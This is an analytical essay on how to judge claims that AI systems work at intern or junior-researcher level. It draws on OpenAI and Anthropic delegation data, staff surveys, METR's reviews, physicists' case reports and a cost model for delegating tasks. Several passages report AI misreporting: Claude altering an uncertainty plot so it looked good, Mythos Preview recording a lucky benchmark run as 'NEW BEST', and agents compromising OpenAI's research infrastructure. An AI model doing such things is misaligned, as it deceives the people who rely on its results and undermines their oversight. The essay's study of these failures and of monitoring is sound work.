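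Some of the best evidence that the agents are useful is a decline in researchers' use of human technical support. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. An AI classifier's errors can't explain these declines. But they are evidence about troubleshooting, which was the work of experienced colleagues, not interns.

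OpenAI has a good case under the later, narrower definition, which sets no minimum success rate, allows human direction and doesn't mention choosing research questions. Agents that complete 35% of day-long tasks alone, and more with help, are clearly doing research tasks. The Information reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

A definition without a success rate is easy to meet, since one completed three-day task would arguably be enough. OpenAI could have made the goal informative by setting a test in advance, such as success on half of a random sample of three-day tasks, judged by outside researchers. Without such a test, a manager can accept that OpenAI met its goal and still not know whether to give an agent her next three-day task.

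### Anthropic's share-of-work measure

Anthropic tries to measure how much of all its research work AI does, so its figure depends less on researchers' choices about what to delegate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this measure as one of three ways for the public to follow AI development, along with the oversight of agents and the use of computing power.

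Anthropic rates its work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. Claude "leads" a task at AL4, where it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. None of the work reached AL5, and more than 90% was at least a collaboration between people and AI.

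IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at these figures. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. The index gives more weight to work that takes people longer.

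Anthropic's 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%. OpenAI's figure is a success rate for delegated tasks in one time band, while Anthropic's is a share of all the work it sampled. Leading a task also requires less independence than completing it without help. If Claude did most of a task and an engineer corrected the work and wrote the last part, Claude might still count as having led it, but OpenAI would record an intervention.

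A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because having AI changes which work a company does. Suppose people lead 100 hours' worth of work. Claude then makes charts so cheap that the company orders another 35 hours' worth, which it would never have paid a person to make. Claude now leads 35 of 135 hours, or 26%, though people still lead everything they led before.

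The scale may also partly explain the steep rise since February. A task counts towards the 26% only once Claude does most of it, so many small improvements that push tasks over that threshold can look like a sudden jump. The Claude model that rates the work may also rate it too generously because it is Claude's. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor key metrics such as these.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used other internal evidence to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check that judgement. The estimate also doesn't show that any single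 agent could do an intern's job, because it concerns the company's overall progress, and a lab could speed up by using thousands of narrow, unreliable agents that couldn't do that job.

The word "supervise" in Anthropic's definition includes automated checks as well as oversight by engineers. One system checks agents' actions before they happen. IT之家 reports that this system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions in August, or over 20,000. Other software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and roughly 50 with the highest priority go to human reviewers. A manager at another company who gives Claude the same task with only the supervision an intern gets would be running it under quite different conditions.

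### How often scientists follow up

Scientists outside AI companies also stay involved in work they delegate. In *Science at the Frontier* (November 2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. All three authors work for OpenAI, one as a contractor. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output.

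The other two-thirds were not necessarily successes. Scientists may give up or do the work themselves after a useless answer, and they may ask about a good answer because it interests them. Most requests were also much smaller than the tasks OpenAI gives its agents, with reading and writing making up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The one-third figure is therefore a rough guide to how often people go back to a chatbot's answer, but it is little evidence of whether an agent can work alone for a day.

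Within the same scientific task, scientists followed up with ChatGPT more often when a request required greater expertise. A change of task can't explain this difference, although they may also have checked those answers more carefully because more depended on them. Either way, a manager who plans her time based on an agent's easy tasks will probably set aside too little for the hard ones.

The scientists also used ChatGPT for some of the early thinking that OpenAI's agents rarely seem to do. When exploring possible directions, they often asked it to propose what to investigate. Once they were developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. Proposing ten research ideas is safe to delegate even to a system with poor judgement, because a scientist can discard nine in a few minutes. None of these records contain the kind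 of evidence needed to justify letting the system pick one and spend a month's computing budget on it.

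## What colleagues and supervisors report

People who work with an AI system every day notice things that usage records leave out, such as whether it understands why a task matters. OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep their agents, while Anthropic asked its staff more directly whether Claude could replace a junior colleague.

The question came from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to stronger safety measures as its models become more capable. A model would reach one threshold if it could do the whole job of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Anthropic would then have to identify the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

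In this threshold, "entry-level" means able to do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic wrote that the threshold required "robust, long-horizon competence", and that a model could do most of a junior researcher's short tasks without meeting it. The company expects a junior researcher to investigate problems, work with colleagues and guide their own work over several weeks.

### From tests to opinions

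Anthropic reports its assessments in system cards, which it publishes with new models. For Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, it could rely mostly on tests. One set consisted of scaled-down versions of research projects its staff had worked on. Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to do most of these wouldn't meet expectations as an entry-level researcher, so it took a score below 0.6 to mean that the model hadn't reached the threshold. Opus 4 scored 0.355.

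Six months later, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 in February 2026, and Anthropic reported 0.65 for Claude Mythos Preview in April. Scores rose even more steeply on a test of making low-level code run faster. Opus 4's best speed-up was about 73 times, while Opus 4.6 reached 427 times with an experimental set of tools. Anthropic thought an expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300 times.

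Failing these tests could rule a model out, but passing them could never show that it had crossed the threshold. A person who passes a programming test may still be unable to run a three-week project. Anthropic described the tests as short subtasks that a junior researcher might face on any day. Once Claude passed most of them, they gave no information about whether it could do the rest of the job, and Anthropic came to rely mainly on its staff's opinions.

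| Model | Staff surveyed | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 4 | None thought so |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 | None thought so, but two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | At first, two said it already could and three said it probably could within three months; none after follow-up, by Anthropic's count |
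| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | One said it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance within three months |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic changed both the question and the people it asked. For Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, it asked whether the model could completely automate a junior researcher's work. For Opus 4.6, it asked whether better tools could make the model a "drop-in replacement" within three months. The Opus 4.5 group came mainly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while the Opus 4.6 group included people in maintenance roles. Anthropic explained that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but that people who rarely use a model can't judge it well.

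Even with these differences, the first answers for the last two models were oddly similar. Five of 16 people (31%) thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher or soon might, and five of 18 (28%) thought the same of Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model. Staff may have raised their standards as they got used to better models, or the surveys may be too small to detect a real change.

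For Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic decided in advance that it would rule out the model having reached the threshold if fewer than half the participants thought it could automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold. With 18 participants, the first condition would still be met if eight said Claude could do the whole job. Anthropic set no such rule for Opus 4.6.

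A count also hides differences between teams. If two people say Claude can replace a junior colleague on their team and 14 others say it can't on theirs, all 16 could be right. A manager would learn more from the two or three respondents whose work resembles her own.

### The Opus 4.6 survey

Several of the five people who gave Opus 4.6 a good chance of replacing an entry-level researcher also gave answers that conflicted with this. For example, some doubted that it could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

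METR, which had access to the survey questions and summaries of the follow-ups, disputed this result in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). One of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 people gave the model less than a 50% chance and one gave no clear answer.

METR also worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, though it saw no sign of strong pressure here. Anthropic had a good reason to follow up on contradictory answers, but it contacted only people whose answers implied high capability, so the follow-up could only lower the count. Some of the other 11 may also have misread the question, for instance by imagining a more senior researcher.

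A more serious problem was that the lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought replacement was 45% likely had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was impossible. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told participants at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs to its decision about the threshold, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". An employer who asked staff which of an applicant's weaknesses would make him unsuitable would probably get a less favourable picture than one who asked what he was like.

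METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. The review wasn't entirely independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but Anthropic removed nothing from it.

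Surveying more people would have helped only a little, because employees would still have been guessing how well Claude might work with tools nobody had built yet. They may not even know how much Claude helps them now. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Anthropic's 16 respondents estimated their productivity gains from Opus 4.6 at between 30% and 700%. Some of that range must reflect real differences between their jobs, but some is probably guesswork.

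The respondents' descriptions of Claude's work are more useful than their votes. According to Anthropic, several said that Opus 4.6 sometimes finished an entry-level researcher's week-long task in under a day, with some hand-holding. But it overlooked side effects of its changes that the tests didn't cover, and it struggled to revise a plan when new information came in. The heavy users of Opus 4.5 had similarly said that the model excelled at well-specified tasks but lacked an employee's understanding of the overall goal. The two groups were chosen in different ways but noticed much the same weakness. A manager can respond by telling the system what the work is for and checking whether the result serves that purpose.

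Anthropic also looked at records of how its staff used Opus 4.6 and found a "significant number" of real tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This is better evidence against the job reading than the survey is, because it concerns actual work and compares the model with the right reference group. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had published the number of tasks.

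### A new threshold

By April 2026, Anthropic had changed the threshold. Under version 3.1 of its policy, a model crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. Anthropic explained that it is concerned about a feedback loop in which AI development accelerates itself.

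Measuring acceleration makes sense for that purpose. As METR pointed out in its review, AI could speed up progress enormously while people still chose the direction of research, so waiting for full automation could mean noticing the danger too late. But the new threshold is no longer much use for comparing models with junior staff. Anthropic expects that doubling the pace of progress would take far more than doubling its headcount, so a model could replace every entry-level researcher at the company and still fall short of the threshold.

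*Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, argues that the new threshold is too high and that Anthropic should disclose when a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one. Disclosing this would also help employers, since the old threshold is much closer to what they want to know.

The decision about Mythos Preview rested mainly on the judgement of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. The officer concluded that the model was not close to being able to replace the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this conclusion, because the model did so well on any task precise enough to serve as a formal test. It published three examples of the model's failures instead.

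In one of them, a user asked whether Anthropic's own programming interface accepts two user messages in a row. Mythos Preview correctly said it did, but added a wrong explanation of the surrounding code. It then reversed itself, citing documentation from memory, and said the request would fail. When the user asked it to test this, the request went through, which a quick test at the start would have shown.

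In another case, the model finished speeding up a piece of code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded an unusually fast run as "NEW BEST", although its own notes gave a slower typical time. A new researcher might do this once, but a supervisor would expect to explain the problem only once. Anthropic wrote that several of its employees had been working on failures like these for months, and that it doubted more persistent feedback would generally fix them.

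Anthropic chose the examples because they were representative and easy to share, so they illustrate kinds of failure but not how often each occurs. They also show why the model could pass every test and still need close supervision. In both cases, it was able to run the right check but didn't run it at the right time.

Later in 2026, Anthropic still described its best model as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. On 10 November, it announced in an amended S-1 (the document US companies file before selling shares to the public) that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

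The two statements are compatible, because the threshold also applies to a speed-up that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet seen, and a model can help produce that speed-up without being able to do any single researcher's job. Someone who hears only that Anthropic has met its threshold for automated research might conclude that Claude can now replace a junior researcher, which Anthropic didn't claim.

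### Tao's graduate student

In September 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao, who supervises research students, tried OpenAI's o1 on a difficult problem. He said the experience was like advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (quoted in Willison, 2024). With a lot of hints, o1 reached a correct and well-written solution, but it didn't come up with the key ideas and made some significant mistakes. Tao thought earlier models had been closer to an incompetent student.

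The remark spread widely without its context. In an interview the next month, reprinted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024), Tao said people had misinterpreted it and that he hadn't meant o1 was equivalent to a graduate student in every respect. He had compared what it was like to advise the two, which is the supervision reading. In one version of his post, he called o1 a "static simulation" of a student. A real student learns from each hint and needs fewer the following year.

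His comparison is now only of historical interest. *Terence Tao* (Nicholson, 2026), an article on OpenAI's own forum, reports that in March 2026 Tao called current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics. AI has since solved problems that no one would give a graduate student. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared in November 2026. In the same month, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s.

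A manager who relied on Tao's remark today would badly underrate current systems at mathematics. Job labels go out of date faster for AI than for people, so a label is of little use without the model's name and the date. But it would also be a mistake to call the systems "professor-level" and expect them to have all of a professor's other abilities. A system that can prove a famous theorem may still make mistakes that a professor wouldn't, such as treating sixteen repetitions of the same measurement as if they made a program faster.

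### Schwartz's physics paper

David Shih, a physicist at Rutgers University, says that Claude worked "like a graduate student would" on one of his projects. Claude wrote code, ran experiments, made plots and helped write the paper. The university's *When Your Research Partner Is Actually Artificial Intelligence* describes this as the hands-on work a student would normally have done. Shih's comparison is about the tasks and doesn't show how closely he had to supervise Claude's work.

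Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, gives a much fuller account of the supervision in *Vibe physics* (2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website. He describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in theoretical physics using only written instructions, without touching a file himself. After two weeks and more than 110 drafts, he had a paper that he considers rigorous and important. He also found Claude "sloppy enough" that he needed his expertise in the field to judge its accuracy.

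One of Claude's errors was in a plot. Schwartz had asked for a band showing the uncertainty in the result, calculated in the standard way from three kinds of variation. Claude decided that one kind was too large and left it out, then adjusted the curve to make it look smoother. The plot looked great but no longer showed the real uncertainty, and Schwartz realised that he would have to check every step himself.

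Schwartz adds that he would also have checked everything in a new student's first project. By that standard, comparing Claude to a student predicted fairly well how much supervision it would need, but was a poor guide to what the supervisor should look for. He writes that no student would have given him a complete draft after three days and told him it was perfect. Claude could also produce a convincing plot without doing the calculation the plot was supposed to show, and a supervisor who knew less physics might have published the result.

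Duraisamy (2026) quotes Schwartz's estimates that the project would have taken one to two years with a graduate student, or three to five months if he had worked alone without AI. Schwartz says that Claude accelerated his research tenfold. His estimate for working alone implies a speed-up of about 6 to 11 times, so tenfold is near the top of the range. Nobody did the project either of the other two ways, and experts can misjudge such things. But Schwartz would have to have overestimated the time working alone by a factor of six or more for Claude to have saved him no time.

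The estimates also imply that the project would have taken several times longer with a student than if Schwartz had done it alone. He would presumably take on a student anyway, because training physicists is part of his job. Many employers hire interns for a similar reason. An AI system may save a manager more time this summer than any intern could, but in three years it won't be an experienced colleague who knows how her company works.

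Duraisamy confirmed with physicists he knows that the paper was serious research. But it is a single success, on a problem Schwartz chose, and the account of it appeared on the website of Anthropic, which sells Claude. Professors whose attempts failed are less likely to write about them, and Anthropic is less likely to publish their accounts. The case is good evidence that an expert can produce publishable physics with Claude, but we can't use it to estimate how likely another professor is to succeed.

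### Judging research proposals

The Anthropic employees surveyed about Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview complained that the models lacked "taste", a researcher's sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure this in *TASTE*. They showed experienced AI safety researchers pairs of research proposals and asked which was better. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the labels that the researchers were strongly confident about, which left 92 pairs.

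Claude Fable 5, the best model, chose the same proposal as the experts in 60% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time. In November, Sarah Wang reported that newer models did no better in a rerun, and that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

With so few pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about ten percentage points either way. The model may have done no better than chance, but it was probably worse than the experts. The difference in accuracy matters more when there are many proposals to choose from. Suppose a research director picks one of eight proposals in a three-round knockout. If the better proposal has a 77% chance of winning each comparison, the best of the eight wins the knockout 46% of the time. At 60%, it wins 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random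 choice.

The benchmark measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right. Nobody carried out all the proposals to see which produced better research, so a model could lose points for seeing something the experts had missed. A reader commenting on *TASTE* also objected that neither side had much chance to think. By the reader's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little before answering and couldn't search the web. More time might raise both scores, and it isn't clear which would rise more.

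The results also don't show that the models judge research worse than an intern would. The 77% is an estimate for experienced researchers, and people usually develop research taste over years of seeing projects succeed and fail. A first-year intern might score 60% too. So a manager shouldn't let these models choose between proposals, but she probably wouldn't have let an intern do so either.

### Beating 28 experienced researchers

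In the same month, Anthropic published a study in which AI agents did better than experienced people at AI safety research. The agents tried to correct ten faults, such as deception, in small language models without making the models less capable. They proposed a method, tested it on a benchmark for the fault, and used the result to choose what to try next. Anthropic also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks.

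Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' best methods beat the human researchers' methods. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the faulty model and the safety target, compared with 20% for the researchers. The agents' best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't used during development and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start didn't improve the agents' results.

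An agent can come up with better solutions than an expert while being worse at recognising a good idea, as long as it can test its ideas quickly. Suppose that one in ten of a researcher's ideas would work very well, and that she has time to test three. Her chance of finding at least one that does is 27%. If only one in 50 of an agent's ideas would work that well but it can test 100 of them, its chance is 87%. The benchmark scores show which idea works best, so the agent doesn't need to judge that itself. This would also explain why the researchers' ideas didn't help, since a better starting point matters less when an agent can try 100 directions.

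Carrying out a single proposal in TASTE could take months, and even then people might disagree about whether the result was valuable. A research director has to choose between proposals before she has any results, and the models did badly at this.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, illustrates how much agents can test at low cost. Nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours on a problem in training AI models, for about $18,000, or $22 an hour. They closed 97% of the gap between a model trained on imperfect labels and one trained on correct ones. A person would need about 20 working weeks to work that many hours.

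The 28 researchers had a single working day each, so the later study doesn't show what they could have done with more time. It is a poor comparison of ability, but a reasonable one for an employer choosing between a day of a researcher's time and a large number of agent runs. People had also done much of the hard thinking for the agents by deciding which ten faults mattered and building tests for them. Anthropic limits its conclusion to faults that researchers already understand well.

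Searching by score can also mislead, as Mythos Preview's search for record scores illustrates. If a measurement is noisy, trying the same thing 160 times will produce a "best" result that is only luck, and if a test has a loophole, a long search is likely to find it. Anthropic guarded against this by checking the winning methods on tests the agents hadn't seen. A manager who asks an agent to reduce wrong answers from her company's customer chatbot can do the same by holding back half of her test questions. She can't do this when she asks which of two new products the company should develop, because that decision has no test questions to hold back.

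## When a human comparison holds for a bounded task

A manager assessing AI systems will find evidence both that they match experienced professionals and that they can't replace junior ones. The table compares the main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it measures | Level it suggests | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | How often graders rate a model's work at least as good as a professional's | Experienced professional (GPT-5.5, 84.9%) | Finding out what the client needs |
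| METR's time horizon | Length of task a model completes half the time | A skilled newcomer's working week (GPT-6 Astra) | Messy work that a computer can't score |
| Remote Labor Index | Share of freelance projects a client would accept | Far below a professional freelancer (Claude Fable 5, 15.8%) | Office work and back-end software |
| Humanity's First Exam | Easy questions a model gets right on every try | Above ordinary people on single tries (GPT-6.2 Astra) | How consistent people are |
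| Ability profiles | Level on each of several abilities | None yet in human terms | Whether strengths make up for weaknesses in real work |
| OpenAI's records | Delegated tasks that agents finish without help | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, with no figure for interns | Tasks researchers kept for themselves |
| Anthropic's staff surveys | Whether colleagues think a model could do a junior's job | Below an entry-level researcher (Claude Mythos Preview) | Few respondents, who were partly guessing |
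| Experts' case reports | One project under close supervision | Graduate student (Claude Opus 4.5) | Failed projects that nobody writes about |

In most of this evidence, AI systems do best when someone has already defined the task and can check the result, and worst when they have to notice for themselves that something is missing or wrong.

Some of the apparent disagreements arise because the sources cover different things. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test different kinds of work. METR measures single tasks, while Anthropic asked its staff about a whole job.

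The gap between METR's results and OpenAI's records is harder to explain. METR's tests reportedly put GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon at about 40 hours, but in OpenAI's records, agents reached 50% unassisted success only on tasks of about three hours. OpenAI's tasks are probably messier, and its count excludes any success that involved human intervention. The two may also measure human time differently. METR times newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers in one comparison. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a three-hour task would take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours, and the two results would roughly agree. OpenAI describes its measure only as "the estimated time a human would take", so we can't tell whether its estimates assume that familiarity.

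None of the studies in the table gave interns the same work as the AI systems. Anyone who wants to call a system "intern-level" at a particular task still has to make that comparison.

### Conditions for a valid comparison

Suppose a developer calls a system "intern-level," and a research manager wants it to repeat last month's experiment on a smaller model. The label is a good reason to delegate the task only if the developer tested the system on similar tasks. GPT-5.5's scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index show how much results can vary with the kind of work.

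The task also mustn't require an ability that nobody tested. Prunty and colleagues warn of "hidden" capabilities, which employers take for granted in people but can't assume in AI. If the developer's test used only clean data, it doesn't show whether the system would notice a corrupt file. The manager can find out by giving the system a deliberately corrupted file.

The developer has to name the reference group and say how closely people supervised both the AI system and that group. GPT-4's bar exam score put it in about the top 10% of one group and in the bottom half of another. "Intern" could mean an undergraduate in her first week or a doctoral student in her third month. More than half of the successes by OpenAI's agents on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved human intervention, so a fair comparison would give interns the same amount of help.

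Tools, time and background information have to match too. For METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, 61 machine learning experts made 71 attempts at seven research tasks under conditions equivalent to those for AI agents. The agents, which ran on 2024 models, all beat the experts when both had two hours, but the experts beat the best agent when both had eight. A developer could have called the same agents better or worse than experts by choosing the time limit.

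Managers don't always notice how much background information they leave out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, describes a problem that researchers first studied in aviation. Experienced people sometimes overestimate what a junior colleague knows and give incomplete instructions, and the junior may not dare to object. An AI agent may not object either, because developers train it to follow instructions and it tends to agree with its user. If the manager forgets to say which version of the data to use, the agent may pick one without asking.

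She also needs to know the system's floor performance, meaning its worst results across repeated tries and small changes to the task. A system with a good average can still fail some tasks every time. Prunty and colleagues argue that predictability matters more than a high success rate, because a manager can plan around failures she expects.

The manager's checks have to catch the failures that occur. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the maintainers' automated tests on 38% of the issues. When METR's staff reviewed some of its submissions by hand, they found none that a maintainer could merge as it was. If that held for all the submissions, the tests caught only 62% of the failures. The model is old, but any manager who relies on a single automatic check could miss failures in the same way.

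Someone has to repeat the test whenever the model changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well below the human average on a visual puzzle test, while Gemini 3 Pro scored above it. A manager who keeps 20 finished tasks with known answers can rerun them on each new version, and should also rerun them when the tools or standard instructions change.

### A rule for deciding whether to delegate

If the manager has tested the system on her own tasks, she can decide whether to delegate without comparing it with an intern. She needs five quantities:

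- H, the cost of doing the task herself
- C, the cost of briefing the system and checking its work
- p, the system's success rate on this kind of task
- d, the chance that her check catches a failure
- L, the loss from a failure she misses

If she catches a failure, she does the task herself at cost H. If she misses it, she loses L. She should therefore delegate if

C + (1 − p) × (d × H + (1 − d) × L) < H

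Suppose a task would take her 3 hours, briefing and checking take half an hour, she catches 90% of failures, and a missed failure does damage equivalent to 20 hours of her time. The average loss from a failure is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 20 = 4.7 hours. For p, we can use two of OpenAI's rates of unassisted success, 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code.

| Task | Success rate | Expected cost of delegating |
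|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% | 1.5 hours |
| Writing serving code | 25% | 4.0 hours |
| Average of the two | 52% | 2.8 hours |

Delegating saves time when the success rate is above about 47%, so a manager who knew only the 52% average would delegate both kinds of task. If she had one of each, she would spend 5.5 hours, slightly less than the 6 hours she would need to do both herself. But if she delegated only the monitoring, she would spend only 4.5 hours. A manager who knew only that a system was "intern-level" would miss this difference between tasks in the same way.

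OpenAI's rates are only a stand-in for p. Its researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so another manager's success rate may be lower. But the rates leave out successes that needed only a quick answer from a researcher.

The answer also depends heavily on what share of failures she catches. If she caught only 62%, as the automated tests in METR's study may have done, the system would need a success rate of about 74% to be worth using. If she caught every failure, the last term would disappear and the rule would become p > C/H, the same break-even rate as in the GDPval formula. Even the serving code would then be worth delegating, with an expected time of 2.75 hours.

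Of the five quantities, d is probably the hardest to estimate, because people don't know about the failures they have missed. The manager could plant ten mistakes in finished work and ask a colleague to check it, but she will tend to plant mistakes she can imagine, which are likely to be the kind people make. Real system failures that someone discovered later make a better test.

Estimating p takes more trials than most people expect. If the system succeeded at eight of ten past tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, so it may be below the required 47%. The manager can reasonably start delegating anyway, since 80% is her best estimate, but she should keep recording the results.

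The rule leaves out the price of running the system, which she can add to C. This price hardly matters for easy tasks on a cheap model, but it can matter a lot for heavy users. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers' coding agents cost up to $23,000 a day.

### Splitting a task into parts that someone can check

A manager can often improve these numbers by dividing the task. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which she delegates a piece of work only if someone can verify the result precisely. If a result is too subjective, costly or complicated to verify, she splits the work further until she has a way to check each piece. Before the work starts, she also sets the agent's role, its budget and how often it must report progress.

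She could split the repeated experiment into four steps: loading the data, training the smaller model, calculating the results and drawing the chart. Suppose the system succeeds at each step 80% of the time, failures are independent, and she catches every failure. If she checks only at the end, all four steps will be right 41% of the time. If briefing and checking take half an hour and redoing the whole task takes three hours, delegating takes her 2.3 hours on average.

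If she checks after each step instead, she has to redo only the step that failed, which takes 45 minutes. With 12 minutes of checking per step, her total expected time falls to 1.4 hours, although she spends more time checking. Splitting the task stops being worthwhile if checking a step takes more than about 25 minutes.

Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "complexity floor", below which tasks are so short, predictable and low-stakes that delegation isn't worth the effort of arranging and verifying it. They note that for high-stakes work, close monitoring can make an AI agent more expensive than a person.

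The framework also helps with L, because it treats reversibility as a basic property of a task. Nobody can unsend an email to a client, so if an agent only writes drafts, the manager has a chance to catch a mistake before it does any harm.

The proposal is mainly about large networks of agents that bid for tasks and delegate parts of them to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues don't test it on real work. Its main weakness for a manager is that every part of a task can pass while the whole fails. In a literature review, for example, every citation can be correct even though an important paper is missing.

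Some of these limits come from the way employers organise work. *On Jaggedness* argues that existing jobs reflect what made sense before AI, and that employers now have a strong incentive to make them easier to divide. Reorganising the work could be worth the effort for a monthly report, but hardly for a one-off investigation.

Splitting the work also gives the manager more to oversee. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents an expert can supervise before getting too tired to notice errors, but don't give a number. OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once. If handling several agents lowered the share of failures a manager catches from 90% to 70%, delegating the monitoring task would take 2.2 hours instead of 1.5.

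### Supervising AI like a junior colleague

Lawyers have begun to apply their existing rule for supervising assistants to AI. Rule 5.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules makes lawyers responsible for supervising nonlawyers who help them, such as paralegals. In *Who supervises the system?*, Meyers and Adler (2026) recount that the association changed the last word of the rule's title from "Assistants" to "Assistance" in 2012. The association's comments on the rule also cover services that rely on technology, and in 2024 it issued Formal Opinion 512, its guidance on generative AI.

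This rule of conduct applies the supervision reading of "intern-level" and settles who answers for a mistake. According to an article in the National Law Review, the lawyer who deployed the assistant is accountable, whether that assistant is a first-year associate or an AI agent. A lawyer can follow the rule without believing that an AI system works at the level of a paralegal, but she can't use it to predict which mistakes the system will make.

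The comparison is also awkward legally. Meyers and Adler write that the profession built its supervision rules around people and limited tools, and that an agent is neither, because it has "no license to lose or judgment to train" yet chooses its own next steps. According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), Oregon's bar applies the duty to supervise to the company that provides the agent, rather than treating the agent as the lawyer's assistant. This makes some sense, because a lawyer can't discipline a chatbot but can demand test results from the company. The lawyer still has to check the agent's work, and Oregon State Bar's *Formal Opinion No 2026-208* (2026) calls for greater care with agents because they act without immediate human intervention.

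Checks that work well for juniors can miss AI errors, partly because agents act so quickly. The National Law Review article points out that an agent can take a dozen consequential actions, such as sending emails and changing records, between two status calls. A weekly meeting may be enough for a trainee who is unlikely to send an important email without asking. Many law firms' AI policies also focus on catching invented facts and citations, which doesn't help once an email has gone out.

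Some harm doesn't show up in the finished work. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training. A supervisor who read only the agents' results might never have found out. To guard against this kind of failure, she needs a record of what the agent did and limits on what it can reach, which few managers would think to arrange for an intern's first chart.

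The decision rule shows how much this can matter. Suppose an intern succeeds at a three-hour task 70% of the time and an AI system 80% of the time. The manager developed her half-hour check over years of working with interns, so it catches 95% of the intern's failures but only 60% of the system's. If a missed failure still loses her 20 hours, and we leave aside wages and running costs, delegating the task takes an average of 1.7 hours of her time with the intern and 2.5 with the system. If she had relied on a job-level claim based only on success rates, she would have chosen the system and lost more time.

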